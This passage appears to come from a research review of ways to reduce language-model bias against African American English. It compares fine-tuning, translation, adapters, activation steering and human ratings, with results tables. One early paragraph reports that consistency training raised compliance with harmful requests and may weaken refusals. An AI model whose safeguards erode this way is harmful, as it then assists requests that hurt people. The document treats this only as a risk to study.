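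None of the four methods trains a model on its own scores. The closest, BiasEdit, changes some of the model's weights until the two sentences are equally probable, so neither sentence is the reference. If even this symmetric goal has side effects, there's no reason to assume a one-sided goal avoids them.

Consistency training can also make models comply more with harmful requests. In experiments by Africa and Mani, the average compliance score rose from 0.003 to 0.113 on a scale from 0 to 1, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Training on SAE scores might also weaken refusals. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-3.1-8B often declined to rate tweets, but it will probably decline less often after training on examples that all end in a number.

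### How to check for anchoring

Reporting each dialect's average score before and after training would be the easiest check. Take these invented averages for rudeness:

| | SAE average | AAE average |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 2.4 | 3.2 |
| Training works as designed | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Model becomes more lenient towards both | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Model becomes harsher towards SAE | 2.8 | 2.8 |

The average scores converge in all three outcomes, so we can distinguish them only by measuring how scores shifted from the untrained model. Even that comparison can't detect a premium that was already in the SAE scores.

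Researchers can test whether a preference survives by forcing the model to choose. They would take pairs in which both tweets get the same score for intelligence and ask which writer is more intelligent. The order of the tweets must be random, because Chua and colleagues found that swapping it can change the answer. Kondapally and colleagues set aside a tenth of their pairs, or about 200, for testing. If all of these had equal scores, a model with no preference would usually pick the SAE tweet between 43% and 57% of the time, so 70% would be clear evidence of a preference. Researchers should also ask which writer is more stupid, in case the model tends to name the SAE tweet whatever the question.

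Equal ratings can also hide different probabilities. Suppose a model gives these probabilities to three possible scores for intelligence:

| Score | SAE tweet | AAE tweet |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The most probable score is 3 for both tweets, but the average is 3.3 for the SAE tweet and 2.7 for the AAE tweet. Kondapally and colleagues found differences like this in LLaMA-3.1-8B before fine-tuning. For traits such as intelligence and articulation, the final ratings were similar, but low scores were generally more probable for AAE tweets and high scores for SAE tweets. There were exceptions, such as a middling score for stupidity, which was more probable for SAE tweets. If fine-tuning removes the preference rather than just hiding it, each of the five scores should become about as probable for AAE tweets as for SAE tweets.

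Finally, researchers can leave some traits out of the training and test the model on them, as Chua and colleagues did with biases. They should leave out both traits of an opposed pair, because a model trained on politeness could infer rudeness from it. If the gap also closes for the omitted traits, the model has probably learned something general about dialect. If the gap stays the same, the model has only learned to answer the questions it trained on. If it widens, the training has a side effect like the kind Chand and colleagues found. The same test works for dialects left out of the training, such as Appalachian English or Nigerian Pidgin. If scores for those dialects don't improve, the model may only have learned to add points for AAE.

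## Other references that have been tried

Copying the SAE score to both texts of a pair changes the AAE score whether it was too harsh or too kind. Other researchers have relied on SAE only in part or used another reference, such as the text's own dialect or human readers. Most of them worked on tasks other than rating a writer's traits, so their results are only indirect evidence about the tweet pairs.

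### Correcting only in the writer's favour

In *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021), Zhou, Sap and colleagues started with about 86,000 tweets that human annotators had labelled toxic or non-toxic. They suspected that many of the toxic labels on AAE tweets were wrong, so they had GPT-3 translate AAE tweets into what they call white-aligned English. (They avoid "standard" because they think no dialect should have that title.) They then ran two classifiers on each translation, one trained on the original tweets and one on translated tweets. If an AAE tweet had a toxic label but either classifier classed its translation as non-toxic, they changed the tweet's label to non-toxic.

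Of the 8,260 toxic AAE tweets, 954 (12%) changed label. One of these complains about bad texters and ends "if I forget about yo ass". GPT-3 changed the last two words to "you", the translation passed, and the tweet lost its toxic label. Three of the researchers read a random 50 of the 954 tweets and agreed with 84% of the changes on average. If that sample is typical, they would have rejected about 150 of the 954 changes.

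They then trained a new classifier on the corrected labels:

| | Original labels | Corrected labels |
|---|---|---|
| Non-toxic AAE tweets flagged as toxic | 16.84% | 12.69% |
| Tweets by African American authors flagged | 12.61% | 10.60% |
| Tweets by white authors flagged | 7.24% | 6.93% |
| Gap between the two groups of authors | 5.37 points | 3.67 points |

The first row depends on test labels that probably have the same bias as the training labels. The other rows are better evidence because they come from 12,000 separate tweets whose authors had stated their race in a survey, though reading the gap as bias assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often. The gap narrowed even though the rate for white authors also fell. The best data-filtering method that Zhou and colleagues tried cut false alarms on AAE tweets almost as much, to 13.71%, but left the gap between the two groups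 of authors at 5.31 points.

Here is how this one-way rule would differ from copying if a developer applied it to rudeness scores, using two invented pairs:

| SAE score | AAE score | AAE target when copying | AAE target when correcting one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In the second pair, copying makes the AAE writer look ruder because of a sentence somebody else wrote. The one-way rule prevents this, because the AAE tweet keeps its old score if a translator adds an insult. The rule still fails when a translator removes an insult, so all of its mistakes let abuse through. That is safer if the main worry is wrongly hidden tweets, but not for the people being abused.

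One-way correction also leaves the second pair two points apart. It doesn't satisfy the fairness condition, and a researcher who looked only at the score gap would rank it below copying.

Zhou and colleagues "strongly caution" against using their procedure in practice, because GPT-3 had probably seen few varieties of AAE and language models sometimes add toxic language. The one-way rule protects writers from added toxic language, but not from a translation that gets the meaning wrong. Zhou and colleagues recommend using pairs written by people, such as those Groenwold and colleagues collected.

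### Translating before the model reads

A developer can also translate the input into SAE without changing the labels or the model. *A Multi-Agent Framework for Mitigating Dialect Biases in Privacy Policy Question-Answering Systems* (Klisura, Bernaga Torres and colleagues, 2025) does this for questions such as whether an app sells its users' data. A model receives a short description of the user's dialect and translates the question into SAE. A model given a second prompt then answers the translated question from the privacy policy. The first model compares the answer with the original question and can send it back for revision at most twice.

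These are F1 scores, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, for SAE questions and for the same questions in rural AAE:

| Model | SAE | Rural AAE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, plain prompt | 0.394 | 0.344 | 0.050 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with translation and review | 0.601 | 0.588 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain prompt | 0.469 | 0.349 | 0.120 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with translation and review | 0.549 | 0.527 | 0.022 |

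The gap shrank by about three quarters or more. But GPT-4o-mini also gained 0.207 on SAE questions, which need no translation, so most of the improvement must come from the more elaborate prompts and the review. With a few worked examples, the plain prompt already scored 0.605 on SAE and 0.573 on rural AAE. The full system with examples added only 0.006 and 0.022, respectively.

The review also made some results worse. Without examples, the reviewing model changed 23% of the first answers. About 63% of those changes fixed an error and 24% introduced one. With examples, the full system lowered DeepSeek-R1's SAE score from 0.581 to 0.533 and increased the largest difference between any two dialects from 0.064 to 0.073.

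Klisura and colleagues used a program that applies grammatical rules to turn SAE questions into dialect questions. Translating these back into SAE mostly means undoing the rules, which is easier than translating a real tweet.

We can predict without an experiment that translation would close the score gap on the tweet pairs if it matched the SAE half of each pair, since the model would then rate the same text twice. Both versions would get the SAE score, which is the outcome Kondapally and colleagues wanted from fine-tuning, and no training would be needed. However, every rating would need a fresh translation, and a mistake such as reading "juvi" as "juvenile detention" would directly affect the rating of the person who wrote the text, whereas in fine-tuning it spoils one training example among many.

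### Aligning AAE with SAE inside the model

Translation can also happen in the model's internal representations. *TADA* (William Held, Caleb Ziems and Diyi Yang, 2023) trains an adapter, a small set of added weights, so that a dialect text produces nearly the same representation as its SAE version. Part of the training pulls the two representations together. Another part is adversarial, meaning that a second network is trained to tell them apart while the adapter is trained to make it fail. Training the adapter takes only 1,000 sentences, and developers can then combine it with components trained on SAE for particular tasks.

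*TADA* reports consistent gains on language-understanding tests in four dialects of English, including AAE. The test texts were again generated by rule. *DADA* (2023) is more fine-grained. It uses a separate adapter for each grammatical feature and combines them to suit the text, which improved a model built for SAE across five dialects. Later methods include LoRDD, an adapter for guessing words in game conversations, and DialectGen, which adjusts the encoder (the part that reads the text) in systems that generate images and other media.

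All of these methods treat the SAE model as correct, which makes sense for their tasks because the tests have right answers and models get more of them in SAE. Ratings of sophistication and laziness have no right answers, so aligning the representations would carry over any bias the model has toward SAE, before the model receives the trait to rate.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* objects that translating the input into SAE "erases the dialect rather than mitigating bias against it". The model itself remains as prejudiced as before, so writers still face that prejudice when the system fails to recognise their text as AAE. Translation can also drop features that SAE has no form for, such as habitual "be". Klisura and colleagues share some of this concern, writing that translation may reinforce dominant norms.

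The objection is weak when a user asks a question about a privacy policy, because the user wants a correct answer and loses little if the system paraphrases the question. It is much stronger when the model judges or edits the text itself. It also applies to adapters, because perfect alignment would remove every sign from the representation that the writer used AAE.

### The text's own dialect as the standard

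*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* proposes that the right continuation of a text is one in the same dialect, whether AAE or SAE. The team split each AAE tweet and its SAE version into a beginning and an end, gave models one beginning with both ends, and asked which end followed better. Five of the six models chose "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room" to follow "But I ain't doing no dishes".

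Over the whole corpus, four models chose the SAE ending after an AAE beginning between 55% (Llama-3.1-70B) and 70% (Phi-3 Medium) of the time. Gemma-3 instead chose the AAE ending 63% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 chose each ending about half the time after either dialect, so the context hardly affected its choice.

These percentages depend heavily on where the team cut the sentence. When they cut at the midpoint instead, Phi-4 went from choosing AAE 40% of the time to 60%. They explain that an ending taken from the other version can repeat or omit a word at the join, and models avoid it for that reason. They therefore rely more on probabilities. Write x for a beginning and y for an ending, with the dialect as a subscript:

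b_SAE = log P(y_SAE | x_SAE) − log P(y_AAE | x_SAE)

b_AAE = log P(y_AAE | x_AAE) − log P(y_SAE | x_AAE)

The values b_SAE and b_AAE measure how much more probability a model gives to the ending that matches an SAE or AAE beginning, and are negative if it favours the other ending. The bias score is the average of b_SAE − b_AAE. If a model favours the SAE ending by 40 after an SAE beginning and by 20 after an AAE one, b_SAE is 40, b_AAE is −20 and the bias is 60, which is about what the team measured for Phi-4. All six models had a positive score wherever the text was split into beginning and ending, and scores were highest for negative concord ("ain't nobody").

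Part of that preference for SAE may come from spelling variation rather than prejudice. People spell the same word many ways in tweets, so each spelling gets a smaller share of the probability. Whatever the cause, a writing assistant that follows these probabilities will turn a user's AAE into SAE.

### Steering toward the writer's dialect

The team then tried to change the preference without training. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal state as it runs. They computed the list from 7,000 pairs. For each pair and each layer, they subtracted the internal state after the SAE beginning from that after the AAE beginning. They then averaged the differences and scaled the average to length 1.

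Real layers hold thousands of numbers, but if a layer had only two and the average difference was (3, 4), that difference would have a length of 5 and the scaled direction would be (0.6, 0.8). With a strength of 0.8 and a layer weight of 0.5, the procedure would add 0.4 times that direction, or (0.24, 0.32), at every word piece.

To choose the layers, the team scrambled the AAE features in the input and restored the correct internal state in one layer at a time. They steered the four layers where this did most to bring back the preference for an AAE ending, which worked better than steering four random layers or the middle four.

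For comparison, they also fine-tuned each model with LoRA, the technique Kondapally and colleagues used, but on endings that matched the dialect of the beginning. The table gives the percentage of matching choices on 2,000 test pairs:

| Model | AAE, untreated | AAE, LoRA | AAE, steered | SAE, untreated | SAE, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 39.3 | 45.1 | 58.3 | 89.1 | 88.7 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 32.6 | 42.7 | 56.9 | 79.7 | 78.2 |
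| Mistral Small 3.1 | 29.5 | 41.6 | 50.1 | 88.6 | 88.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled) | 43.8 | 50.9 | 66.2 | 75.5 | 72.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 42.9 | 51.8 | 61.0 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 41.3 | 53.7 | 65.4 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

Steering raised matching after AAE by 18 to 24 points, and LoRA raised it by 6 to 12, while matching after SAE changed by less than 3 points. The untreated figures differ from those in the first test because the items differ. Gemma-3's untreated figure dropped from 63% to 43%, which is another reason to trust the improvements more than the absolute levels.

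Steering made the models somewhat worse on SAE. Perplexity on SAE text rose by less than 5% in five models but by 19% in Phi-3 Medium. At the highest strength the team tried, Phi-4's matching after SAE fell from 89% to 68%. This makes sense, because the method pushes every input towards AAE, including SAE inputs, and works only while the push is small. Scores on general knowledge and mathematics tests changed by at most 2.5 points.

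The three AAE speakers on the research team compared steered and unsteered continuations of 200 AAE openings without knowing which was which. They judged the steered one a better match for the writer's dialect 73.0% of the time and the unsteered one 9.8%, with ties in the rest. They also found the steered one more natural 63.3% of the time and the unsteered one 10.6%. They flagged 35.2% of the unsteered continuations as exaggerated or stereotyped AAE, compared with 5.1% of the steered ones, so the unsteered models did sometimes write AAE, but badly.

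Users may not want a model to use African American English (AAE), even if it does so well. The study cites work by Sandoval and colleagues (2025) in which Black users wanted to choose when a model uses AAE. It is easier to defend a model that keeps the user's dialect when completing their sentence than one that replies to them in that dialect.

This evidence is about continuations. The team didn't ask for ratings of intelligence or rudeness, and the closest thing they measured was sentiment. With steering, the share of pairs in which both versions got the same sentiment label rose by 4 to 14 points, compared with at most 5 with LoRA. But agreement doesn't show whether the steered model labeled AAE tweets less negatively or SAE tweets more negatively than before.

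Using a text's own dialect as the reference for trait scores also needs a clearer definition. An AAE tweet could count as articulate if it reads well to people who know AAE, but then those people are the reference.

### A majority of rewordings

A model's own answers can supply the reference, without choosing one version as the standard in advance. Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, put the same question to a model in 4 to 15 wordings, took the majority answer, and trained the model to give that answer to all of them. For wordings where the model was unsure or disagreed with the majority, they also moved its answer probabilities towards those for wordings where it was confident. They skipped any question where no answer won more than half of the wordings.

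A dialect pair has two versions (V = 2), so a score needs both votes for a majority. If the SAE text scores 2 and the AAE text scores 4, neither score has a majority and the method skips the pair. If both score 3, it trains on 3. The method would therefore train only on pairs with no gap to close.

Adding more versions doesn't solve this by itself. If three SAE wordings all score 2 and three AAE wordings all score 4, the vote is tied and the method skips the case, even though the dialect gap is clearest there. If a fourth AAE wording also scores 4, the target becomes 4. Choosing how many versions of each dialect to include therefore means choosing the reference, much as choosing the weight w does for a single pair.

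Still, the experiment is a rare comparison of two references on the same data. Hejabi and colleagues also tested an older method, swarm distillation, in which each wording serves as the target for the others. That pulls all of them towards their average, like the midpoint of a pair. For the model Qwen2.5-3B on 11 datasets, these are the average changes in percentage points:

| Reference | Agreement between wordings | F1 |
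|---|---|---|
| Average of all wordings | −0.38 | +1.40 |
| Majority answer | +11.62 | +8.94 |

The majority answer worked best because it was often right, but it did little for accuracy where it wasn't. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, agreement rose from 85.0% to 87.0% while F1 fell from 11.5 to 10.0. Tweets carry the same risk, since a majority can be prejudiced too. Hejabi and colleagues also varied only the phrasing of the instructions, not the dialect, and they list open-ended answers and other languages among the things they didn't test.

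### Asking for fairness

The easiest remedy, which uses no reference, is to instruct the model to rate both dialects fairly. Kondapally and colleagues also tried this. It reduced bias when the model rated both tweets of a pair side by side, and for several traits when the model rated one tweet at a time, and it sometimes beat fine-tuning. But the effect depended on the wording of the prompt and varied from run to run, so they prefer fine-tuning. They report that fine-tuning shrank Cohen's d for half the traits, but the paper is inconsistent about which ones. Intelligence and articulation, for instance, appear in one list of traits that improved and in a later list of traits that got worse.

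Instructions had a smaller effect on continuations than training did. Telling the six models to treat AAE and SAE as equivalent raised matching after AAE by 2 to 6 points, and adding four worked examples raised it by 5 to 10 points.

Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, had one model answer, a second criticise any stereotypes in the answer and a third revise it. Without the criticism and revision, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose "janitor" over "software engineer" for 14 of 15 AAE writers and 8 of 15 SAE writers. Adding these steps reduced the bias in all three models, and step-by-step reasoning also reduced it in Claude Haiku.

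These results come from only 15 pairs, and in three of them the two versions differ by a single letter, as in "doing" and "doin". A language model graded the answers for bias, and it could itself be biased. An instruction to be fair also doesn't specify how high the scores should be.

### Human labels, with dialect as an extra task

*Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness* (Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth, 2024) used labels from human annotators as the reference. It trained one model to detect both whether a post was offensive and whether it was in AAE, with most of the network shared between the two tasks. The hope was that a model that can recognise AAE won't mistake it for offensiveness. This is the opposite of the adversarial training in *TADA*, which is meant to make the dialect undetectable.

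The training data was about 45,000 online posts, and a classifier guessed which were in AAE. Adding the extra task to a model that otherwise judged only offensiveness raised F1 on AAE posts from 0.787 to 0.808 and barely changed it on other posts, from 0.854 to 0.851. The model wrongly labeled 35.4% of inoffensive AAE posts as offensive, down from 37.2%. The rate for other posts was about 19%, so most of the disparity remained.

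Adding dialect detection as an extra task didn't help consistently. On detecting lewd posts, F1 for African American English (AAE) fell from 0.842 to 0.836. Spliethöver and colleagues also trained a model on five kinds of judgment at once, including whether the offence was intentional. Its F1 for offensiveness in AAE posts was 0.816 without dialect detection and 0.806 with it.

Of the methods that don't rely on SAE, this is one of the closest to the original problem, because it concerns judgments of real AAE text. But it assumes the annotators were right, and Spliethöver and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may have mistaken the dialect itself for offensive language.

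### Ratings by AAE speakers

Zhou and colleagues recommended recruiting AAE speakers or experts to label toxicity. A similar approach for trait scores would train the model on such readers' ratings of each text. The two texts in a pair would then get equal targets only if readers who know both dialects rated them equally, so a rating difference caused by a translator's omission would no longer be treated as prejudice. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Kondapally and colleagues trained on such ratings, and the AAE speakers in the steering study compared finished continuations.

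The obvious obstacle is the time needed for rating. Rating all 4,038 texts in the 2,019 pairs three times on each of twelve traits would take about 145,000 judgments, or about 400 hours at ten seconds per judgment.

A sample of 200 pairs would be enough to choose between references, and the same plan would then need 14,400 judgments, or 40 hours. If readers' rudeness ratings vary about as much between tweets as LLaMA's do, the average for each dialect would be accurate to within about 0.25 points. LLaMA's side-by-side averages are 0.78 apart, so the sample could show which one is closer to the readers' average. Each reader should see only one tweet from a pair, because the ratings may otherwise reflect the comparison. Readers may also use the five-point scale differently from the model. If they rarely give high scores, both of the model's averages would look too high.

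*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) extends a modest number of human judgments to a whole system. It starts with a model that chooses the better of two answers and states its confidence, then adjusts that confidence until, within each group of cases, it matches how often people made the same choice. Suppose a model is 80% confident in the SAE answer whenever the other answer is in AAE, but AAE speakers choose the SAE answer in only 55% of those cases. The correction would lower the confidence to about 55%. If the speakers did see a difference between the answers, the correction wouldn't force the confidence to 50%.

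*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* defines its groups by the order of the answers, their length and whether the judge's own model family wrote them. It doesn't include dialect, though the mathematics allows any group that a developer can identify. The correction also reproduces the preferences of whoever supplied the judgments, so using ordinary crowd workers as the reference could make a model more prejudiced against AAE.

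AAE speakers won't all agree either. They may differ over a reclaimed slur or a regional phrase, and averaging three people's scores hides those differences. Still, their scores are the only reference here that could show that the SAE score is wrong.

| Reference | Cost | Known result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE scores, copied to both texts (Kondapally and colleagues) | Text pairs and fine-tuning | Cohen's d fell for half the traits when the model rated one tweet at a time | Copies errors in the SAE scores and translations |
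| SAE, only to clear a tweet (Zhou and colleagues) | Translations and retraining | False alarms on AAE fell from 16.84% to 12.69% | Lets abuse through if the translation softens it |
| SAE translation as input (Klisura and colleagues) | Extra model calls for every question | Gap on privacy questions fell by about three quarters or more | Removes the dialect and leaves the model unchanged |
| SAE representations (*TADA*) | 1,000 sentences and a small adapter | Gains on artificial dialect tests | No results for trait scores |
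| The text's own dialect (*LLMs Silently Correct African American English*) | 7,000 pairs and access to the model's internals | Matching continuations up 18 to 24 points | Sets no level for trait scores |
| Majority of rewordings (Hejabi and colleagues) | Many versions of each text and fine-tuning | Agreement up 11.62 points across prompt wordings | A pair that disagrees has no majority |
| No reference, only an instruction or a critic (Kondapally and colleagues; Ullasci and colleagues) | Longer prompts or extra model calls | Less bias in several tests | Unstable, with no control over the score level |
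| Human labels plus dialect detection (Spliethöver and colleagues) | Labelled posts and a dialect classifier | F1 for offensiveness in AAE up from 0.787 to 0.808 in the single-judgment model | Learns the annotators' prejudices |
| Ratings by AAE speakers | About 40 hours for a sample of 200 pairs, 400 for all | Recommended by Zhou and colleagues, who did not train on them | Expensive, and readers may disagree |
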